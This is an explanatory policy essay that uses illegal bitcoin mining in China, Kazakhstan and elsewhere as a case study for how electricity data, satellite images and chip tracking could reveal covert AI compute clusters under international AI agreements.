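Illegal bitcoin miners in China probably use more electricity than the Soviet enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk did. A bitcoin mine is a building or a row of shipping containers full of specialised chips that run day and night, so it puts the same kind of large, steady load on the grid as an AI cluster. Some owners hide their mines because the state has banned mining, and others because they steal the power.

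Mining differs from AI in having a public total. Bitcoin machines compete to guess a number that meets a rule, and the software adjusts the difficulty so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes. Each success adds a "block" to the public record. Anyone can therefore work out how many guesses the whole network makes per second, which miners call the hashrate:

hashrate ≈ difficulty × 2³² / average seconds between blocks

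The result depends partly on chance. With about 144 blocks a day, a one-day estimate has an error of about 8 per cent (1/√144), and a one-week estimate has an error of about 3 per cent.

Miners measure hashrate in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second. Two machines that the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) lists for 2025 would draw 21 and 26 MW per EH/s. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, equates 100 EH/s with about 1,300 MW, or 13 MW per EH/s, which fits newer machines. An estimate of a country's mining load from its hashrate is therefore accurate only to within a factor of about two, and is less accurate if many miners use old machines.

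### Underground mining in China

China banned bitcoin mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the country's recorded hashrate fell to practically zero in July and August. In September it jumped to 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29 per cent of the world total, and in January 2022 the share was 21.11 per cent.

The Congressional Research Service quotes Cambridge's estimate that the bitcoin network drew an average of 12,300 MW in 2022. China's 21.11 per cent share would be about 2,600 MW, or nearly nine reference clusters. The network's total power is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly which machines are running. At the end of January 2024, Cambridge's best guess was 19,000 MW, with bounds of 9,100 and 44,000 MW. Applying the same proportions to the 2,600 MW would put China's underground load in early 2022 between about 1,200 and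 6,000 MW.

The Cambridge researchers inferred China's share from totals that four mining pools gave them, grouped by the location of miners' internet addresses. A miner can disguise this location by connecting through a server in another country. In their data, Germany and Ireland together accounted for 5 per cent of the world's hashrate, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either.

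They also doubt their own figure of zero for July and August. Miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s within a month, so many had probably kept running behind foreign servers until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. If so, the best public estimate was zero for two months while the actual load was perhaps 2,000 MW.

Later estimates come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Luxor combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and on how many run software like its own, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) gives Luxor's estimate for China in late 2025 as about 145 EH/s, or 14.05 per cent of the world total. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives about 115 EH/s, or 12.2 per cent, for mid-2026. At 13 to 26 MW per EH/s,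 the mid-2026 figure implies a load of 1,500 to 3,000 MW, or five to ten reference clusters, five years after the ban.

A 2024 survey of miners, cited by the Congressional Research Service and covering about 48 per cent of the network's hashrate, gave a very different result. It put the United States at 75.4 per cent of reported power use, and China was not among the top five countries. The survey assigned miners to the country of their headquarters, and people who mine illegally have little reason to answer.

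None of these estimates uses China's electricity statistics. A load of 1,500 to 3,000 MW would use 13 to 26 TWh a year, much less than the 207 TWh difference between China's generation and consumption totals for 2025.

The estimates don't show where in China the mines are, either. Sources in the mining machine trade told TheMinerMag that brokers were shipping many machines to Xinjiang, a region that covers a sixth of the country, but the publication could not confirm this. In December 2025 a former executive of a mining machine manufacturer claimed that inspections in Xinjiang had shut down at least 400,000 machines, cutting the world's hashrate by 100 EH/s, or 8 per cent, in a day.

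TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked the claim against figures reported by individual pools. Two North American pools had the steepest drop, about 200 EH/s, during a cold snap that led American miners to cut power use. Pools of Chinese origin fell by about 100 EH/s, but they serve miners in many countries. Most of them recovered within days, though one, SpiderPool, stayed about 20 EH/s down.

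That remaining loss would be 260 to 520 MW, close to the reference cluster's load. Outsiders found the loss within four days, though they could only guess that it was in Xinjiang. TheEnergyMag also suggests that some miners there may have switched off during the inspections and restarted afterwards, which would have left no lasting gap.

### Kazakhstan in 2021

Many Chinese miners moved to Kazakhstan after the ban, and the government there noticed them through ordinary demand statistics. On 30 September 2021, about three months after the ban, the energy minister told the cabinet that electricity consumption had risen by 7 per cent in a year, according to the government's website, PrimeMinister.kz (2021). Growth was normally about 2 per cent. The minister and the grid operator, KEGOC, attributed the increase to mining.

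On 5 November the vice-minister of energy put the extra load at 1,000 to 1,200 MW, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*. He said only 50 mining companies had registered and the rest worked "in the shadows" (The Diplomat, 2021). In December the ministry estimated that unregistered miners used about half of the sector's electricity (Qazaq Green, 2021).

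The ministry's reasoning was a simple version of the residual method. Consumption for 2021 was 113.89 TWh, up 6.1 per cent, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *Amendments in the field of electric power industry, construction of generating plants* (2022). With normal growth of 2 per cent, it would have been about 109.5 TWh. A constant load of 1,100 MW would use the extra 4.4 TWh in five and a half months, which fits miners arriving over the summer. Growth in the southern part of the grid was 12 per cent.

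The excess was about eight times an assumed error of 0.5 per cent in the national total, so it was easy to see. A single reference cluster running all year would have raised growth from 2 to about 4.4 per cent, not far above the 3.8 per cent that Kazakhstan recorded in 2025.

The rise was easier to see than to explain. Part of the growth may have been recovery from the pandemic. KEGOC began rationing electricity on 15 October, after three large coal plants had shut down, and did not directly blame miners at that point (bne IntelliNews). The ministry had a reason to blame miners rather than failing power stations. The Cambridge data support the ministry's account of the miners' arrival but not its estimate of their load. Kazakhstan's 13.22 per cent share of the hashrate in January 2022 implies about 1,600 MW, well above the ministry's figure. Some of the difference could come from miners elsewhere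 who connected through Kazakh servers.

KEGOC cancelled all planned supply to miners from 24 to 31 January 2022 (Qazaq Green, 2022). On 8 February the government received orders to find the illegal mines. From 18 to 20 February, ministry and police teams stopped 34 sites in four regions with a combined load of 202 MW, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. If unregistered miners were drawing 500 to 600 MW, the teams found 34 to 40 per cent of that load in three days, about eight months after the Chinese ban.

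### Iran, Malaysia and Venezuela

Mining in other countries is smaller, and outsiders know about it mainly from hashrate. The last column of the table converts Philpot's hashrate figures to megawatts, at 13 to 26 MW per EH/s.

| Country | Date | Hashrate (EH/s) | Implied load (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kazakhstan | Mid-2026 | 15 | 200–390 |
| Iran | Before the strikes of February 2026 | 9 | 120–230 |
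| Iran | Mid-2026 | 2 | 26–52 |
| Malaysia | Mid-2026 | 6 | 80–160 |
| Venezuela | Mid-2026 | 6 | 80–160 |

The figures for Iran are probably too low, because heavily subsidised electricity lets its miners afford to run old, inefficient machines. The Antminer S9, a standard model from the late 2010s, needs about 98 MW per EH/s. If all of Iran's miners used it, 9 EH/s would take nearly 900 MW.

Iranian mining is closer to a government project than the Kazakh mines were. Philpot describes it as a state-linked way to turn electricity into money despite sanctions. In late February 2026, American and Israeli strikes hit Iran's energy infrastructure and led to emergency power cuts, and the country's hashrate fell by more than three-quarters. Outsiders could track the drop from pool data and other market signals without any Iranian electricity figures.

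Pool data can also mislead about Iran. Cambridge recorded a fall in Iran's hashrate from 3.75 EH/s in August 2021 to 0.23 EH/s in January 2022. Either most Iranian miners stopped within those five months or they began connecting through servers abroad, and the location data don't show which.

In Malaysia, illegal miners have often wired their machines in ahead of the meter, so the electricity they use is counted as grid losses. Even if all the mining in the table were illegal, it would use only 0.7 to 1.4 TWh a year, about the size of a 0.5 per cent error in the roughly 200 TWh the country uses.

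A utility can find this kind of theft by comparing the electricity delivered to each street with the electricity billed there. Suppose a transformer supplies 100 homes that use an average of 500 watts each, or 50 kilowatts in total. If someone on the street runs 20 mining machines at 3.3 kilowatts each, the transformer delivers 116 kilowatts, but the bills still account for only 50. The same comparison at a large substation would immediately expose the reference cluster, but only the network company has both readings.

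Venezuela has the smallest electricity system of the three. On 7 May 2026, with electricity demand at a nine-year peak, its government reaffirmed a total ban on mining. Philpot nevertheless estimates that the country's hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. He cites a specialist on Venezuelan mining who says the state does the overwhelming majority of the country's mining, on power that the national grid can't use, while the ban falls on private miners who draw on the residential grid. The specialist's account is the only evidence for this division, and Philpot can't tell whether the state added machines or ran its existing ones more.

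### Counting mines in the United States

Most American miners have no need to hide, so the United States shows how well statisticians can measure mining load when nobody is concealing it. The EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) explains that this is still difficult because mines range from a single computer to a huge data centre, sit among millions of other customers, and move in search of cheap power. Their owners also often don't publish how much electricity they use.

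The EIA identified 137 mines from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and mining companies' replies to letters from members of Congress. The 10,275 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten cite covers only the 101 mines whose maximum power use the agency could establish. The agency had both a location and a capacity for only 52 mines.

If the 101 sites ran at 80 per cent of capacity, a rate based on information from a few mines, they would consume about 70 TWh a year. The EIA also made an estimate from Cambridge's figure for the electricity used by mining worldwide in 2023. It assumed that the American share was still 38 per cent, as in January 2022, which gave 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6 to 2.3 per cent of American electricity consumption. That range spans 66 TWh, as much as 25 reference clusters use in a year.

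The EIA collects output figures from nearly every American power plant, and these showed signs of mining at five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. Generation there rose sharply from 2021, when miners set up at the plants, and more of the output was used on site. But the agency knew which plants to check from press articles and company reports.

America's share of the world's hashrate grew from 3.4 to 37.8 per cent between January 2020 and January 2022. In January 2024 the EIA, the country's main source of energy statistics, obtained emergency approval for a compulsory monthly survey of miners. It withdrew the survey on 1 March, after bitcoin companies went to court, and the Congressional Research Service found in April 2026 that the EIA had not tried again. More than four years after the growth in mining, the EIA still had no direct measurement of this load.

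### How a state-run cluster differs

Kazakhstan's illegal miners were hiding from a government that wanted to find them and had the meters, bills and police to do it. A state hiding its own cluster could use all three to help conceal it. The discovery of illegal mines within months is therefore a poor guide to how long a state's cluster would stay hidden. Outsiders also relied on growth figures published by the Kazakh government, and a state hiding a cluster would have a strong reason to alter such figures.

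One Chinese mine had official help. From 2017 to 2020, a company in Fuzhou, Jiangxi province, ran 160,000 mining machines that used a tenth of the city's electricity, according to a state television report that Silicon UK describes. The city's Communist Party chief, Xiao Yi, allegedly told government departments to falsify statistics and reclassify the company's power use. The company posed as a cloud computing business and "put up a performance" for visiting officials. TechNode (2021) reports that the project began as a $1.69 billion "supercomputer computing service center".

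If each machine drew 1.4 kilowatts, like an Antminer S9, the mine could have drawn up to 220 MW, about three-quarters of the reference cluster's load. The Party's discipline inspectors announced Xiao's expulsion in November 2021, four years after the mine started. In August 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power (Caixin Global, 2023). Xiao was a city official who had to hide the mine from his superiors, a problem a national government would not have.

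Hashrate is just as important for detecting hidden mining, because miners have to send their work to a pool to get paid. This lets Luxor estimate China's mining without any Chinese electricity data. An AI cluster doesn't produce public data like this and can keep its results on site, so outsiders would have no signal like SpiderPool's missing 20 EH/s.

The closest substitute is a count of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China as a whole. But the count changes only when companies sell or scrap chips, so it can't show that a cluster has switched on.

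An AI cluster's size makes it harder to hide than an illegal mine. The 34 Kazakh sites averaged 6 MW, below the roughly 10 MW at which satellites reliably detect computing sites. Chinese miners also kept operating by scattering small mines and using off-grid power, according to the Cambridge researchers. A single 300 MW AI site would draw as much power as about 50 of the Kazakh mines and need a correspondingly large substation and cooling plant.

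Mines also have thousands of independent owners, some of them careless. TheEnergyMag reports that officials seem to have tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang until operators boasted about it on social media. In 2021, Chinese inspectors found hundreds of miners using electricity at public institutions (Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms*, 2021), where almost anyone with access to a socket could set up a machine. A state, by contrast, could choose and vet everyone who worked on its cluster.

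The Kazakh mines attracted attention partly because they arrived within one summer on a grid that was already short of working power stations. A government planning a cluster could build a power station first, then switch on the chips over a year or two. There would then be no shortage to investigate, although the new power station would still need fuel.

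## How should electricity evidence be used to check an AI agreement?

Unlike Kazakhstan's government in its search for illegal miners, the parties to an AI agreement would have only the powers the agreement gave them and what they could learn from outside. Researchers who have proposed ways to check such agreements disagree on how much electricity data would help.

### What the proposals say

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ten ways to catch a violation. Energy monitoring is one of the five that need no permission from the suspected state. A foreign government could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. If it knew how much energy a site received, it could estimate how much computing the site did. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations,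 and that a state could mask the consumption or put the cluster inside a power station.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that if states have to declare their data centres, even rough information about power use could show that a declaration is incomplete, though it would reveal very little about what a site computes. They also expect states to resist sharing details of their grids, which have military value.

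Scher and Thiergart list power grid analysis and "power accounting" as possible checks. Power accounting compares the power a declared site should need with the power it draws. But they doubt that power use can reveal secret sites, because a state could spread its chips over many small ones. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement and names power monitoring as one of several ways to locate existing chips, alongside supply-chain records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as 19 homes use, so electricity data could help to find only violations thousands of times larger than the limit.

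*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring power with sensors beside the chips in declared data centres, where an unexpectedly high draw would suggest undeclared work. It does not propose monitoring the grid, and the likely reason is in its comparison of the resources that AI uses. Large AI projects use specialised chips that take up a lot of space, so inspectors can track them without prying into unrelated business. Electricity also needs large power stations, but nearly everyone uses it, and it is hard to trace from a power station to all its users.

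### What each level of access would expose

With no access, outside analysts would rely on public data, satellites and intelligence. With shared data, they would also have the host state's list of power stations and large loads, and its grid operator's records. With physical access, inspectors could install meters and visit sites at short notice. The table gives the main sign that each level of access adds.

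| How the state hides the load | No access | Shared data | Physical access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves it out of the accounts | A residual, in small countries | A large load with no named customer | A meter at the substation |
| Adds it to losses or household use | Little, unless the region is small | Grid readings that don't match the bills | Checks of the network company's meters |
| Replaces a smelter on the same site | Missing alumina, cold potrooms | Nothing, because the load looks the same | A single visit |
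| Uses wasted wind or hydropower | A dry spillway, turning blades | Output records from each turbine | An extra cable at the plant |
| Splits it into ten 30 MW sites | Cooling equipment at some sites | Ten large customers to explain | Ten visits |
| Builds its own power station | A plume or waste heat | A plant missing from the list | A visit, once someone finds it |
| Declares it as a commercial data centre | Nothing | Nothing | A count of the chips, a fast meter |

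Shared data would help most against false electricity accounts on a large grid, where outside estimates are of no use. It could also turn a suspicious finding into evidence of a violation. If the state has promised to declare every power station above a certain size, leaving one out is a breach, whereas without a list, a station with no obvious customer is only odd.

The state could still edit its records before handing them over. Harack and colleagues describe a technique called a cryptographic commitment that would make this harder. Each night the grid operator could run the day's readings through a public formula that turns them into a short code, and send only the code abroad. Years later, inspectors could pick a day at random, ask for the readings and recalculate the code. If anyone had changed a single number, the codes would not match. The check would not catch readings that were already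 false when the operator computed the code.

Sharing grid data is a military risk, because a map of substations and large loads would help an enemy choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could feed their data into a computer that neither controls alone. It would compare the host state's declared grid with the other side's estimates and report only whether they agree. They say either side could abuse this. Foreign analysts could enter invented estimates and use the results to map the real grid. The host state could use the results to work out what foreign intelligence knows and what it has missed.

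Inspectors with physical access to a site can compare its power use with its declared chips, but with a sizeable margin of error. A site with 100,000 H100s may draw anywhere from 174 to 203 MW, so an owner with efficient cooling could add nearly 17,000 undeclared chips and stay within that range. Scher and Thiergart note that a mixture of old and new chips makes the comparison harder. The sensors that Baker and colleagues propose would avoid the uncertainty about cooling, but a precise check might need one for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Sensors on whole racks would be cheaper but less exact.

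A power reading is much better evidence that a site is off than of what a running site is doing. If a 300 MW site draws almost nothing from the grid, it can't be training a large model, as long as inspectors have also checked its generators. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, MIRI's draft would require chips to be switched off if inspectors can't verify their use, with continued checks that they stay off. A meter could do much of that checking without revealing anything about the owner's models.

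### Combining weak signs

Most of these signs have innocent explanations, so analysts need a way to add them up. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the state is cheating / chance if it is honest)

Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a state is running a covert cluster, or odds of 1 to 19. They then find an unexplained residual that is three times as likely to appear if the state is cheating as if it is not. The odds rise to 3 to 19, or 14 per cent. Next they find that the country's smelters received too little alumina for the metal they reported. This is four times as likely if the state is cheating, so the odds rise to 12 to 19, or 39 per cent.

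The factor of three depends on how often honest countries have such a residual. In the hypothetical country that uses 300 TWh, an alarm set at twice the error would go off in 31 per cent of years with the reference cluster running. It would go off by chance in 2.3 per cent of honest years, so it is 13 times more likely under cheating. But late returns and revisions also produce residuals. If they raise the alarm rate in honest years to 10 per cent, the factor falls to about three. For the whole of China, the alarm would go off in 2.6 per cent of years with the cluster and 2.3 per cent without it, so analysts would learn almost nothing from it.

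Multiplying the factors is correct only if the signs are independent once analysts know whether the state is cheating. The residual and the missing alumina may not be. If customs officers failed to record a shipment of 363,000 tonnes of alumina, analysts would conclude that the smelters had made 188,000 tonnes less metal than reported. If they then used the lower output to estimate the smelters' electricity use, their estimate would be 2.6 TWh too low. The same error would therefore produce both the missing alumina and a 2.6 TWh residual.

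Suppose, for example, that the residual appears in 60 per cent of cheating countries and 20 per cent of honest ones. If half of the honest countries with an alumina mismatch also have the residual, the two signs together are only 4.8 times as likely in a cheating country as in an honest one, instead of 12 times. The probability of cheating is then 20 per cent, about the same as with the alumina mismatch alone.

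Analysts therefore learn more from evidence that comes from a different kind of data. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power records and satellite images fail for different reasons. A cluster disguised as a warehouse may still draw too much power for one, and a cluster with a disguised power supply may still need visible cooling equipment. If a satellite image of unexplained cooling equipment were ten times as likely with cheating as without it, the image would raise the probability of cheating from 39 per cent to 86 per cent.

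### What false alarms cost

If an accusation has a 39 per cent chance of being correct, about six in ten accusations would be wrong. That is strong enough evidence to justify a question and perhaps a visit, but not sanctions.

The boom in ordinary data centres makes false alarms more common. If it doubled the share of honest countries with an unexplained residual, the factor of three would fall to 1.5 and the 39 per cent to 24 per cent. False alarms would also use up inspections. Suppose the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide grow in number by 20 per cent a year, and the operators of one new site in ten file their paperwork late or under the wrong heading. That would leave 7 to 27 innocent but unexplained sites a year. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. An AI agreement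 with a similar quota could use all its inspections on sites with paperwork errors.

Each unnecessary visit also exposes some of the owner's secrets to foreigners, and after several the government may become less willing to accept another.

### How nuclear inspectors handle anomalies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. According to Baker and colleagues, it tests separately whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For an AI agreement, meters at declared data centres help check correctness, while electricity balances, plumes and substations help check completeness. Completeness is harder to check because no single visit can prove that nothing exists elsewhere. The IAEA also uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections, and it has often learned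 of violations from national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for ambiguous findings, and electricity evidence fits them fairly well:

1. A standing commission asks for an explanation. If grid losses rose by 2.6 TWh, the state might produce a supplier's late return and end the matter.
2. If it can't, inspectors look harder at the suspicious area, for instance by asking for hourly readings from one region and the names of its largest customers.
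3. The parties allow more intrusive checks than usual, such as visits to buildings that the agreement normally leaves alone.
4. In an extreme case, the other side demands that some or all of the state's declared AI clusters be switched off during the investigation.

They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't get away with a string of small, ambiguous violations. A state might refuse to cooperate at any step, but the parties could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear agreements do.

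When a nuclear plant's accounts don't balance, the IAEA can have the material measured again, though this is slow and expensive. Past electricity use can't be remeasured, so inspectors can only install meters and monitor use from then on. The state could switch the cluster off during that time, but this would stop its computing and might reveal it. If demand in a region fell by 300 MW within hours of the inspectors' notice, the grid operator's records would show when and roughly where. On a small grid, a frequency sensor might also detect the drop.

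Inspectors also need to know where to go. Wasil and colleagues describe challenge inspections, which the treaty banning chemical weapons lets members request at short notice. They also note that the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres. A residual narrows the location only to a country or province. Even a frequency measurement that located a load to within 50 km would leave a circle of nearly 8,000 square kilometres to search. Electricity evidence would therefore have to lead to satellite images or a human source before it could justify a visit under rules like these.

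### Searching for power or tracking chips

Supporters of electricity as a search tool can point to the chips that a tracking system would miss, such as the million or so with no traceable owner. A state could also make its own chips, which Wasil and colleagues list as a way to avoid customs checks. That state would probably need more power for the same computing, as the Huawei site at Horinger does, so the state best able to escape chip tracking might have the largest load to hide. The power supply also has to be ready before the chips can run, so a new substation could give early warning. This argument is strongest for countries that use up to about 100 TWh a year and weakest for the United States and China, whose compliance matters most to any agreement.

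Koopmanschap and Barten favour using electricity data to confirm other evidence, since a steady load alone doesn't identify a cluster. Once a satellite image or an informant points to a building, a supplier's bill can quickly show whether a supposed warehouse uses as much electricity as a town. They add that a cluster with its own power station would escape this check, and that policies such as President Trump's plan for self-powered data centres may make such a site look normal.

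Scher and Thiergart make the strongest case for focusing on chips instead of power. They argue that a state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 6 MW each, and would willingly pay 30 per cent more to do it. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could watch those factories instead of thousands of buildings. Power monitoring would also pick up many sites unrelated to AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip goes into a monitored site, inspectors have to find the hidden clusters only once, when the agreement begins.

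Even so, Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both chips and data centres, and they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Putting chips first seems right for large countries. Negotiators with limited goodwill should ask for chip registries and site inspections before maps of the grid. On a small grid, a search for unexplained demand takes few resources and can work without the state's help. But a chip registry won't cover chips that disappeared before it began, so the longer governments take to set one up, the more they will have to rely on power use, heat and informants to find them.
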